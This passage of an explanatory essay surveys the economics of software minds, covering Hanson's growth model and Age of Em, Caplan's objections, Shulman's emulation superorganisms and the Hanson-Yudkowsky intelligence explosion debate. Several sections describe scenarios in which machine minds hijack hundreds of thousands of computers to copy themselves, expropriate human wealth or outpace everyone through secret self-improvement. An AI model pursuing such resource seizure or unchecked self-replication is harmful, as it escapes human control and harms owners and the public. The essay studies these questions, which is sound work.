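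The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now tracks twelve indicators, including three from a later version of Nordhaus's list. In July 2026 it found strong evidence of a transformation in two, mild evidence in four and neutral evidence in six, and judged none of it decisive. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both have been rising since well before current AI, and the lab's method counts a trend that has persisted since 2010 as evidence. The lab dropped Nordhaus's test of capital per unit of output because that ratio could fall in an automated economy. The AK formula also implies that it could fall, since cheaper hardware raises output per dollar of wealth.

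Productivity figures are more open to dispute. According to Fortune (2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, director of the Stanford lab, estimated that US productivity grew by roughly 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. The lab's tracker still rated labour productivity growth as neutral in July. Even 2.7% is far from Nordhaus's threshold, and one good year could have other causes.

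One newer indicator comes close to measuring what the AK model requires. It estimates how much of each dollar spent on a product ultimately goes to capital rather than labour throughout the supply chain. A figure of 100% would mean that machines could reproduce themselves without paid human work. The figure is flat or falling slightly in electronics, the industry that makes the hardware for software minds.

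## How the analysis relates to Hanson's economics of brain emulations

Robin Hanson's best-known work is about emulations, but his work closest to the 2010 paper is about machine intelligence of any kind. Sotala pairs the paper only with Hanson's growth model and lists Hanson's 1994 essay and 2008 article separately as work on uploads.

Hanson's growth model begins with artificial intelligence and robotics, and brings in uploading only as another possible route. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) also misses this, presenting the model as being about emulations in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for MIRI. Even Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum is broader than Sotala's label suggests, since he wrote there that machine intelligence "on a human level, if not higher" would be enough to transform growth.

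The two projects probably used different methods, since endogenous growth was only a variation in Hanson's model but was the main subject in the original title of Kaas and colleagues' project.

The only known citation of the 2010 paper is half a sentence by Sotala. When he later explains how copying pushes wages down to running cost, he cites Hanson instead. Sotala was a research associate of the institute that published the paper, and he thanks Anna Salamon for comments, so his citation is little evidence of whether people outside the institute read the paper.

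### What depends on human psychology

Hanson's growth model represents minds as a quantity of labour that costs money to produce, with no wishes or feelings. Investors must recover that cost from the minds' wages, and Hanson points out that this works whether an owner keeps the wages or an independent machine uses them to repay a loan. Falling wages, a growing population of minds and faster economic growth therefore require only that the minds are copyable, can replace workers and compete with one another.

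Hanson's 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, requires much more. An outline in one of his grant applications, George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary*, lists subjects from cooling and buildings to mating, ritual and profanity. Hanson took what academics generally believe about humans and applied it to copies of humans. For example, he expected emulations to mind their poverty less than poor people do today, because nearly everyone around them would be poor too. A program designed from scratch might not care about status at all.

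In *Brain Emulation Economies* (Angle Journal, 2015), Hanson predicted that emulations would quickly dominate the economy once renting one cost substantially less than human subsistence wages. Most people would have to retire, but would live comfortably on their investments. As in the worked example, their income would come from owning capital. Keeping it would depend on emulations respecting human property, so the prospects of biological humans depend partly on psychology. Hanson hoped emulations would respect it for the same reasons that people today don't rob retirees: doing so would endanger legal and financial systems that everyone relies on, and many people have close ties to retirees.

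### Caplan's objections

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, accepted the technology for the sake of argument but attacked much of the rest in a review on Econlib (2016). Hanson expected employers to copy only a tiny, carefully chosen sample of people. In his most far-reaching objection, Caplan asked why they would not choose the most "robot-like" ones, humble workaholics who never complain. Most of what Hanson inferred from ordinary human behaviour would then be wrong. Caplan also thought that owners could motivate emulations with pain or the threat of death, since slaves, unlike free workers, can't quit when they are hurt. He noted that even Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution.

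Hanson replied in his Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em* that workers have always varied in how hard they work and how much they submit. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and they still had plenty in common with people now. He did not rule out slavery, but he thought threats of pain were useful mainly for routine physical labour. In his view, emulations are best compared to the few hundred most productive people alive today, and torture would not make such people more productive in the long run.

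The two economists then tried to measure how much of the book depends on this question. Caplan estimated that at least 90% of the details would be wrong if emulations were robot-like slaves, so Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan judged 80% of the material wrong. Hanson counted only 63% from Caplan's specific objections, and half of those relied on emulations being robot-like in a very literal sense, such as never disagreeing with one another. The character of the emulations matters a good deal to the book, though five pages are a small sample and both judges had a stake in the result.

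It makes little difference to wages, because even free emulations would earn only slightly more than their running cost.

Caplan's objection to Hanson's growth rate applies to every kind of software mind. Hanson assumes that the economy doubles every month. He bases this partly on the pattern of past growth eras and partly on a 3D printer that can make half of its own parts in three days. The printer could copy itself in about a week if the other half took just as long, or in about five weeks if it took ten times as long. Caplan thought that zoning, regulation, shortages of natural resources and any crucial task that emulations did badly would slow growth enormously. He would be amazed if an emulation economy even doubled the world's present growth rate.

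Hanson answered that similar obstacles probably delayed farming and industry, and that growth jumped anyway once people overcame them. This makes a large acceleration more believable, but it doesn't support a figure of one month. Caplan's guess isn't based on a model either. Hanson's own growth model gives a doubling time of 18 months, which is between the two figures.

The speed of emulations could also make human wealth less secure. Hanson's emulations live through millennia in one human year, so Caplan calculated that a 0.5% chance of expropriation in each emulation generation would add up to about 40% per human year. Hanson replied that he had offered only a "reasonable hope", and could say little about what would follow the year or two that the emulation era might last. Caplan expected emulations to be too docile to pose a threat. Whether people keep the investment income that is supposed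 to replace their wages could therefore depend on the emulations' psychology.

### AI as ordinary software

In May 2015 Hanson proposed his next project, a three-year study of AI not based on brain emulation, to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. A later budget for Open Philanthropy came to about $265,000. The study would assume that human-level AI comes from a fairly steady accumulation of software tools, that the tools cost about as much to develop as past software did, and that no single developer dominates.

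Hanson couldn't use human psychology to fill in the details of such a world, so he planned to rely on the economics of software. He would collect models of the cost of writing, testing and adapting programs, then describe near-human AI in the same terms and work out the social consequences. He expected the transition to be easier to forecast than one based on emulations, because software can be valuable long before it reaches human ability. A nearly finished emulation is worth very little, so emulations would arrive abruptly.

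The copying condition would apply to single tasks long before it applied to whole jobs. This resembles the version of Hanson's growth model in which computers take over job types one after another.

### Copies that cooperate

The argument that wages fall to running cost assumes that software minds are separate sellers who undercut one another, but copies of one mind may not compete this way. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

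Such a group could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The group could also test different training on thousands of copies, keep the most successful ones and delete the rest. Emulations who cared about their own survival would refuse to work this way. But when wages barely cover running costs, even a modest advantage would let a superorganism outbid them for hardware, and superorganisms could come to make up most of the population.

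Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that people survive teleportation, where a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Accepting deletion while other copies live on is a bigger step. Still, developers would need only a few capable people who accepted it, and could strengthen that attitude through training.

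A superorganism could also stop copying before its profits disappeared. Sotala describes copyable workers as individually poor but wealthy as a group. In the worked example, they together earn $2,480 billion a year but would have nothing left over unless they found cheaper hardware or limited their own numbers. If one lineage did all the software work and stopped at the monopolist's 37.5 million copies, it would keep about $360 billion a year. A company would need patents or copyright to limit supply this way, but Shulman argues that copies with the same stable values could do it without legal protection.

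A second lineage with equal skills could copy itself until the wage fell back to $20,000, so a superorganism needs an advantage over its rivals or an agreement with them. Shulman suggests that rival groups could enforce agreements through joint inspection teams of copies from each side. The teams would regularly return to an earlier saved state, which would stop their loyalties from drifting and erase any secrets they had learned. Such teams might enforce the kind of limit on copying that Hanson doubted would hold. The same methods could keep a dictatorship in power permanently.

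Sotala is less confident that emulations would cooperate. They might cooperate no better than people do, and large groups of people often fail to pursue a common interest because each member gains by leaving the work to others. Designers could omit self-interest from a mind made from scratch.

Sotala also considers minds that take hardware by hacking. He calculates that one mind could run 12,000 copies of itself on about 350,000 hijacked computers, the size of the largest such network known at the time. This assumes that each computer is a hundred times as powerful as one from 2012 and that a mind needs 10^13 calculations per second. These copies could keep multiplying even if wages fell below their running cost, because someone else would be paying for the hardware.

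### Minds that improve their own design

In Hanson's growth model, software minds become cheaper and more numerous, but never smarter than people. Yudkowsky uses the model to distinguish a general economic speedup, which can come from more workers or better technology, from an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which machine minds design more capable ones. Both are often called a "singularity".

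Yudkowsky compares this loop to a nuclear chain reaction. If each unit of improvement makes k further units possible, the total from one initial unit is 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1−k) when k is below 1. At k = 0.5, progress levels off at twice the initial improvement. If k stays at 1 or above, the sum has no limit.

The length of each round matters too. In the first human-made chain reaction, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that emerged late. Without them, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories resembles the slow reaction, while one that can immediately rewrite its own code or obtain more computers resembles the fast one.

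If developers share the improvements, running costs fall across the market. Sotala cites a planning benchmark on which performance improved about 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003, roughly 43,000-fold from better algorithms and 1,000-fold from better hardware. One benchmark is weak evidence about minds, but an algorithmic gain of that size would cut a $20,000 running cost to less than 50 cents. If a single developer keeps the improvements secret, the result is closer to the monopoly case.

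Hanson expects improvements to spread. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he gives the example of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it never gained a large lead over others and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He also expects leaked information and shared standards to help competitors keep up.

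*The Age of Em* gives fifteen reasons for doubting that one small team could overtake the rest of the world. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces them in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson argues, for example, that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to performance in 60 years of research, and that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture. Muehlhauser agreed with a commenter that the works Hanson cites are weaker than his wording suggests. Hanson was still sceptical in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), where he objected that the scenario requires several things to happen together. An AI would have to find a far faster way of improving itself that worked on a very wide range of tasks, turn from a tool into an agent, and radically change its goals along the way.

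Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from primate evolution, in which human ancestors kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees because genetic improvements in one lineage could not spread to the other. He thinks that AI projects with incompatible designs and secret research could be just as isolated, so a seven-day lead might grow until nobody could catch up. The success of open-source chess programs, which improved faster by sharing algorithms, moved him significantly towards Hanson's position, though he still thought a local explosion more likely. He adds that even if improvements spread freely among machines, they would not easily transfer to human brains, so people would be left behind unless some of the machines wanted to help them.
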